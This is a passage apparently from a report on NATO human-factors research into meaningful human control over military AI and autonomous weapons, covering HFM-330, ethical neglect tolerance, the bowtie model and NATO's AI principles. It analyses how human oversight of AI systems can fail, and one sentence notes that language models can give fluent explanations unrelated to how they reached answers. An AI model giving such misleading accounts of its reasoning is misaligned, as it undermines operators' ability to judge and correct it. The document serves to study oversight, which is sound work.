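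Amoroso and Tamburrini keep people closer to the attack, but accept that one level of control does not suit every weapon. They give the human three jobs: to act as a safeguard when the weapon goes wrong, to be someone a court can hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Their default is strict control over the choice of targets, because the behaviour of autonomous weapons is hard to predict. States could relax it only for internationally agreed exceptions. An exception might be reasonable for defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person's approval could take too long.

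Certification and case-by-case control are compatible up to a point, and a cautious military would want both. They conflict when a weapon has passed its tests but people cannot supervise it in use. Cummings's argument implies that strong enough test results could justify using the weapon, while Amoroso and Tamburrini's implies that test results alone could not, because a person must bear moral responsibility for killing someone.

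### A robot in a tunnel

In one of the workshop's scenarios, a robot goes into a tunnel, where rock might block its radio signal soon after it enters. Control can then depend heavily on decisions made before launch. At the entrance, the commander can decide whether to send the robot at all, whether to arm it, how far it may go, when it must turn back, and what it should do if it meets a locked door or a person. Engineers will have decided months earlier what the robot can recognise and how to test it.

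These decisions are a real form of control. They resemble an advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. HFM-078's contracts between operator and computer had the same basic logic. But if the commander believes the tunnel holds only ammunition and the robot finds a family sheltering there, the order no longer rests on an informed choice.

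Control over the robot therefore ends at the last point where someone can learn what is happening and still change what it does. For a robot with no link, that point is near the entrance, however carefully the commander has written its orders. A robot that only makes a map might frighten the family or block their way out, while one with orders to shoot anything warm could kill them before anyone outside knew they were there.

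Designers can move this point further into the tunnel. The robot could trail a communications cable, drop small radio relays behind it, or stop whenever it loses contact. But a cable can snag, relays can fail, and a robot that stops at the first bend will find little. A longer cable also gives the operator no more control if they are watching six other robots and check this one every ten minutes. Another idea associated with the workshop concerned the time between checks.

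### How long may a system go unattended?

Christopher Miller, an American human-factors researcher, proposed a measure called ethical neglect tolerance. Robotics researchers already used "neglect tolerance" for how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Miller applied the idea to conduct, defining ethical neglect tolerance as how long a system can go unattended before the chance that it behaves acceptably falls below a set threshold.

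An invented illustration shows how this would work. Suppose that the chance of acceptable conduct after *t* minutes without attention is 0.99·exp(−0.01*t*). It starts at 99% and falls by about 1% of its current value each minute. If the commander sets the threshold at 95%, the longest permissible interval is

*t* = 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 4.1 minutes.

An operator would have to check the robot at least that often. The usual formula for how many robots one person can look after adds the time between checks to the time per check, then divides by the time per check. If each check took a minute, the answer would be about five such robots. Earlier HFM groups had wanted this kind of answer when they asked how many vehicles one person could supervise.

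The interval depends heavily on the robot's starting success rate. If the robot starts at 96% instead of 99%, the interval drops from 4.1 minutes to about one minute. If it starts at 94%, nobody should leave it unattended at all. Testers would struggle to tell these robots apart, because one failure in 100 trials suggests a 99% success rate but is also statistically compatible with a true rate slightly below 95%. The trials would also have to resemble the real tunnel, including anything the enemy had put in it.

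A threshold that sounds strict can also leave a high chance of unacceptable behavior over a whole mission. If 95% is the chance that the robot behaves acceptably throughout one interval, and the intervals are independent, the chance that it does so through 14 in a row is only about 49%. Those 14 intervals take less than an hour, and the result holds even if the operator checks on schedule every time. A commander would therefore need a threshold for the whole mission as well as for each interval.

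Someone must also decide which hazards count. Engineers might list collisions and shots at the wrong target, while a lawyer would add damage to a hospital's water supply. People living above the tunnel might object to a robot filming inside their homes. A single probability doesn't show how serious each outcome is, and a 5% risk of shooting a child is worse than a 5% risk of knocking over a crate. Separate thresholds for each hazard would help, but choosing them is a moral and political decision that can't be derived from the formula.

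Miller thought the measure might be better based on changes of context than on time. A robot could patrol an empty stretch of sea for six hours without any change in the ethical situation, whereas a school letting out beside a checkpoint can change it within seconds. Timed checks would be pointless at sea and too late at the checkpoint. It would be better to bring the operator back when the robot meets people, enters a different kind of area or receives information that contradicts its orders.

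The difficulty then is for the robot to recognise that the context has changed. If it mistakes a sheltering family for soldiers, it may not recognise any change. Simple triggers are safer because they require less interpretation. For example, the robot could stop whenever it detects a person, without trying to work out who it is. In the tunnel, it would have to stop without being able to ask for instructions, so the commander would have to accept some failed missions to keep control.

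## From workshop to technical report and NATO policy, 2021 to 2026

HFM-330, the research task group on meaningful human control, spent about four years working out how different people's contributions to the control of a system combine. A commander who sends a robot into a tunnel, for example, shares control of it with the engineers who designed it, the instructors who trained its operators and the lawyers who advised on its use. The group's technical report, *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, came out in December 2025, and NATO announced it on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*.

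Several members came from the earlier groups. Draper had worked on HFM-078 and HFM-170, Shively had presented NASA's teaming research to HFM-247, and Miller had proposed ethical neglect tolerance. Other members were from Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia, which is not a NATO member.

### Control as a property of the whole system

According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, HFM-330 treats meaningful human control as part of a socio-technical system, which includes the people, organisations, rules and culture around the machine. The group argued that such control is not a property of the machine itself. For example, if two crews used the same targeting software but only one had learned where it tends to fail, only that crew might have control.

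The group's working description of control is that people can make informed choices "in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems", to cause an effect they want or prevent one they do not. HFM-ET-178 had referred to the best possible operational outcome, and dropping that phrase makes it harder to present good results as proof of control. The new wording still does not specify who decides which effects are desirable, and a commander and the people living under a drone's flight path might disagree.

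The report distinguishes forms of control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on. A warship's missile defence can illustrate these distinctions. The captain exercises prior control by setting the sector in which the guns may fire automatically, and a weapons officer exercises real-time control by stopping them when an airliner appears. Control is single if one officer makes every choice, and distributed if the captain, the officer and the software's developers each make some. Stopping the guns is direct control, whereas keeping the ship away from a civilian air route is indirect, because it changes what the guns are likely to meet.

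*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by two British government scientists that draws on HFM-330's work, gives several reasons why real-time supervision may be impossible. An enemy may jam the link, the system may have to respond faster than a person can, or there may be too many systems to watch or too much information for anyone to understand. Prior or indirect control may then be the only kind available. Even that may not be enough, and a military with no better option can decide not to use the system.

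The paper also discusses "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy policy. That person has little real influence but may take the blame when something goes wrong, which researchers call being a "moral crumple zone". Distributing control avoids putting everything on one operator, but it risks giving each person too little influence to be answerable. The paper recommends establishing clear lines of accountability and recording who is responsible for which effects. This record has to exist before an accident, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to understate their part.

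### Seventeen candidate methods

HFM-330 identified 17 methods that might help people achieve or check control. Nordic Defence Sector describes methods ranging from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and training for organisations. The group's lifecycle shows when such methods apply. It starts with design, followed by testing, then training and mission planning, the mission and a debrief. Findings from the debrief may send the system back to its designers. Law, policy and organisational culture affect every stage.

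For the design stage, the group drafted example requirements that a defence ministry could write into a contract, covering the six dimensions of control that HFM-ET-178 had proposed. Under these, a person needs freedom of choice, time, an understanding of the system, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour and to change it. One example requires the system to allow "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and the system's state, predict its behaviour, make a decision and carry it out. The brackets are the group's, and each project is supposed to replace the words inside them with something measurable.

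This is the most practical of the group's published ideas, because a buyer can refuse a system that fails an acceptance test. The difficulty is choosing the figures to put in the brackets. Suppose an incoming missile leaves 20 seconds for a decision and trained operators typically need 30. The buyer can reject the system, let it fire without approval, or write "15 seconds" into the contract and declare that the operator is in control. A typical time is also the wrong figure to use, because about half of decisions will take longer.

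Measures of situation awareness are used mainly in testing. A common technique is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator where the vehicles are, what they are doing and what will happen next. The testers compare the answers with the simulation's record. This can reveal that an operator is approving every recommendation without knowing what is going on, but not whether an operator who does know would have had time to intervene.

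*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes advance control directives for mission planning, a kind of contract by which people authorise an autonomous system's later actions. Devitt, a member of HFM-330, intends them for operations that run faster than people can follow and for very slow ones. An undersea drone that waits three months for a particular submarine would be a slow one, since nobody could watch it attentively for that long. The danger is that the directive goes out of date. In case the two sides agree to a ceasefire in the second month, the directive needs an expiry date or the drone needs a reliable way to receive new orders, which is difficult because radio signals travel badly underwater.

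Other methods set out how people and machines share the work. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) applies to human control the kind of reusable patterns that HFM-247 had hoped for. In a case study in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), researchers used some of their methods to envisage soldiers and robots working together on search and rescue. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement* recommends that reviews after a mission cover how people used the system as well as how the technology performed, especially once engineers have retrained the model. It also calls for a way to report a loss of control. Such reporting depends on culture, since an operator who expects punishment for reporting a near miss will probably keep quiet.

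The evidence for these methods is uneven. Human-factors researchers have used measures of situation awareness for decades, but mostly in aviation and without asking whether the operator's control was meaningful. The example requirements, advance control directives and ethical neglect tolerance remain proposals. Small groups of experts have evaluated some design patterns, including the Dutch ones for uncrewed boats, but only on paper or in scenarios. HFM-330 offered the 17 methods as a basis for further research, so a ministry that adopted them would still have to find out whether they worked.

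### The bowtie model, level by level

HFM-330's "holistic bowtie model", which Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) build up step by step in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, shows how such methods relate to one another. The shape comes from safety engineering, particularly in the chemical industry. Engineers put a dangerous event at the knot of the bow tie, what leads up to it on one side, and ways to limit its consequences on the other. For the tunnel robot, the knot might be the moment it mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Training and testing would come before the knot, and an order to cease fire, medical help and an investigation would come after it.

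At the individual level, control is a feedback loop in which a person observes a situation, compares it with the one they want and acts to close the gap. Flemisch and colleagues distinguish control from influence because control requires enough influence to keep the situation within the preferred range. They also note that people often learn only in hindsight whether a decision was right. An officer using an AI system's advice to decide whether to shoot down an aircraft can err by firing or by holding fire, so a design that prevents only one of these errors may increase the other.

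The next level joins the person to the machine. In the model, each follows a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop, which the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised. The two loops may run at different speeds and have different biases, so designers must decide where to synchronise them and provide an interface that connects them. In a partly automated car, the steering wheel can serve as this interface. The driver feels the software's corrections through the wheel, and sensors in it register the driver's movements.

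Flemisch and colleagues also describe an "unsafe valley" between cars that require the driver's constant attention and cars that allow the driver to look away for a time. In the valley, the car drives well enough that people stop watching it, even though it still needs supervision. A military system that gives good advice 98 times out of 100 could put its operator in the same position.

The level above the single system is the system of systems, which consists of several machines and teams whose actions affect one another. The chapter's example is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automated trading programs contributed to it by acting faster than people could manage. A bank could have fully controlled its own program without being able to control the crash. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement* warns of the same problem in military AI. If two allies' air-defence systems respond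 to each other's movements, the situation may escalate even though both crews are following their instructions.

At the next level, that of organisations, the chapter draws on the philosophical idea of guidance control, under which someone can be responsible for a disaster that they could no longer prevent when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving. Likewise, an armed force that sends untrained operators to supervise a weapon is responsible for mistakes that those operators could not have avoided. This is a better argument for prior control than convenience, because it treats earlier decisions as grounds for blame as well as a substitute for supervision.

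The widest levels are society and the global environment. They matter because control can be effective without being meaningful. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drug dealer who has perfect control of an attack dog. Only laws and shared values distinguish the dealer's skill from a police dog handler's.

The model is useful for finding gaps. A team that has spent two years on displays might notice that it has no procedure for handing over to the next shift. However, the model does not show how much training would make up for a poor display, and Flemisch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate the points at which a small change makes a socio-technical system fail. Their evidence for the model consists of examples from history and engineering. A fair test would be to give two design teams the same system, let only one use the model, and compare how many real hazards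 each team found.

### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021, the week before the HFM-322 workshop in Berlin. The HFM groups' work makes some of the strategy's six Principles of Responsible Use much more concrete than others.

| Principle | What it asks of military AI | What the HFM work adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use that comply with national and international law | A place for legal review in testing, but no new interpretation of the law |
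| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Advance control directives and records of who answers for which effects |
| Explainability and traceability | Systems that people can adequately understand and review | Requirements for understanding and predicting a system, and NASA's displays of reasons |
| Reliability | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | Tests of human control as well as of the machine, repeated when the system or its surroundings change |
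| Governability | Suitable human-machine interaction, and the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off | Requirements for time, choice and limits on behaviour, and ethical neglect tolerance |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data | General advice to check training data |

The six dimensions add the most to the principle of governability. An off switch formally satisfies the principle, but under the six dimensions the operator must also have time to reach it, know when to use it and be able to predict what will happen next. Switching off a drone in flight over a town, for example, could be worse than letting it continue. The dimensions add the least to bias mitigation. This is a gap, because software that mistakes one group of civilians for fighters more often than other groups would be dangerous even with a well-trained operator.

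NATO revised the strategy in July 2024. It kept the six principles, paid more attention to generative AI, and called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI. It also warned about the use of AI for disinformation.

There is clearer evidence that policy influenced the HFM work than the reverse. The HFM-330 report relates human control to the principles, and *Context Appropriate Human Involvement* lists them among the things that should govern a system before deployment. In 2022, the office of NATO's Chief Scientist gathered a decade of STO research on AI into one report to support the new strategy. That report presented the research to policymakers, but only after they had written the principles.

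Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence. The JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, emphasises meaningful human control in its AI handbook, but the phrase was already common in diplomacy, law and engineering. There is no clear public evidence that an HFM group shaped a particular principle or a change in the 2024 revision. HFM groups may still have had influence, because national experts who sit in research groups also advise their own ministries.

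### Control in information warfare

Three months after the revision, the HFM Panel held a symposium, HFM-377, on human control in information warfare in Amsterdam on 21 and 22 October 2024. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, the executive summary, reports 180 participants from 28 countries. It describes human control as essential for interpreting data and coordinating military effects. It also dismisses fear of "killer robots" as a perceived problem and calls speed and complexity the real ones. That is too dismissive, since speed and complexity are among the main reasons people fear autonomous weapons.

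Other papers at the symposium dealt with narrower subjects than *Context Appropriate Human Involvement*. Michael Tolston presented *Team Metrics* (2024), on groups of people who jointly control several drones. *Team Metrics* calls for measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness across the whole group, human and machine. Measures of individual operators can miss failures of coordination. For example, four operators may each understand their own drones perfectly while two of them assume that someone else is watching a fifth drone. According to NATO STO's programme, Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken spoke about the ethics of AI decision support on the battlefield, and Erin Chiou spoke about trust in AI agents.

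van Diggelen, Rowa and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, address foreign information operations on social media, which they expect AI to intensify until it may overwhelm human defenders. Simple arithmetic supports the concern. If defenders wanted to answer 10,000 misleading posts a day and a person took one minute to approve each reply, the approvals alone would fill about 21 eight-hour shifts. Control would have to move to earlier decisions about which topics the software may address, which audiences it may reach and what it may say. Some errors would then go out under a government's name before anyone noticed.

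*From exploitation to augmentation* (2024), another symposium paper, warns that AI used in information warfare can exploit people's personal profiles to manipulate them into choices that conflict with their true values. An officer might have full control of such software while its targets lose some control over their own decisions. HFM-330's working description covers the officer but does not protect the targets.

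The most troubling sentence in NATO STO's executive summary urges a proactive approach to cognitive warfare, the contest to influence how people think. It can be read as saying that the results of influence operations should, or already do, "take precedence over the truthfulness of information". It may therefore describe how adversaries behave or recommend that NATO countries do the same. The French version is also ambiguous, because its pronoun can refer to either the approach or the warfare.

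It makes sense as a description, because a hostile government can do as much damage by leaking genuine emails at the right moment as by inventing a story, and defenders who look only for falsehoods will miss some attacks. As a recommendation, however, it is hard to reconcile with responsible use. Deceiving enemy forces is an old and often lawful part of war, but a false story on social media also reaches allied citizens, journalists and voters. Human control does not prevent this, because an officer can make a free, timely and well-informed decision to lie. If NATO countries want their influence operations to be truthful, they will need a separate rule requiring it.

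In 2024, several years after HFM-ET-178 proposed its six dimensions, the symposium also asked for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control. This suggests that the panel's experts still had no agreed way to measure those dimensions.

### Generative AI and the other panels

The HFM Panel studies AI alongside panels that approach it from computing and military analysis. *IST-HFM-225*, from the Royal Military Academy in Belgium, records a specialists' meeting on military uses of generative AI that the HFM Panel held with the Information Systems Technology (IST) Panel in Wachtberg, Germany, from 18 to 20 March 2025. A second meeting, IST-238, followed in the same town a year later. The academy says it was meant to share knowledge of the technology and help start new STO research.

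The System Analysis and Studies (SAS) Panel, whose 2021 conference had included the Norwegian paper on trust, works on language models with the Systems Concepts and Integration (SCI) Panel. According to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*, their task group aims to create a standard framework for assessing such models for defence. Neither IST-238 nor SAS-SCI-207 has HFM in its number, so the Human Factors and Medicine Panel was apparently not a formal partner in either. That is unfortunate, because a standard test of a language model's answers would be of little use in judging whether a tired staff officer can spot the wrong ones.

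The ideas on which the HFM groups had relied are also harder to apply to generative AI. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) compares supervision and teaming as ways to control systems built on foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and adapt to many uses. A drone's operator can compare its behaviour with a plan, but a model that can summarise reports, write code and propose targets has no single normal behaviour, and it may answer the same question differently on different days.

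Tsamados and colleagues see more promise in control that people and machines achieve together, as their subtitle, *from supervision to teaming*, suggests. But teaming with these models has its own problems. HFM-247's version of teaming relied on software that could explain its reasons and estimate its own confidence. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, which would increase the risk of the over-dependence that speakers at HFM-300 warned about.

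*Context Appropriate Human Involvement* responds to the criticism of supervision by spreading control over the system's whole life. Developers would choose suitable training data, testers would examine people and model together, commanders would limit the uses, and everyone would reassess the system when it changed. This is a good answer for a model with a fixed job but a weaker one for a general assistant, because testers cannot try every use an officer might think of. NATO's reliability principle has the same problem, since it requires well-defined uses and much of a general model's appeal is that it does not need them. The simplest solution is to approve particular tasks instead of the model as a whole, and to accept that staff will find this frustrating.

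The question is now a practical one for NATO's own headquarters. The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and supports planning and targeting, reached full technical capability at NATO in June 2026. The software comes from the American company Palantir. Three months earlier, Kunertova (2026) had argued in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation, though not new kinds of vulnerability.

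Software can be technically ready without its users being in control of it. HFM-330's example requirements suggest how NATO could check for that control. During an exercise, testers could insert a wrong target recommendation, freeze the system and ask the officers what evidence supports the recommendation. They could then resume the exercise and see whether anyone rejects the target before the strike goes ahead.
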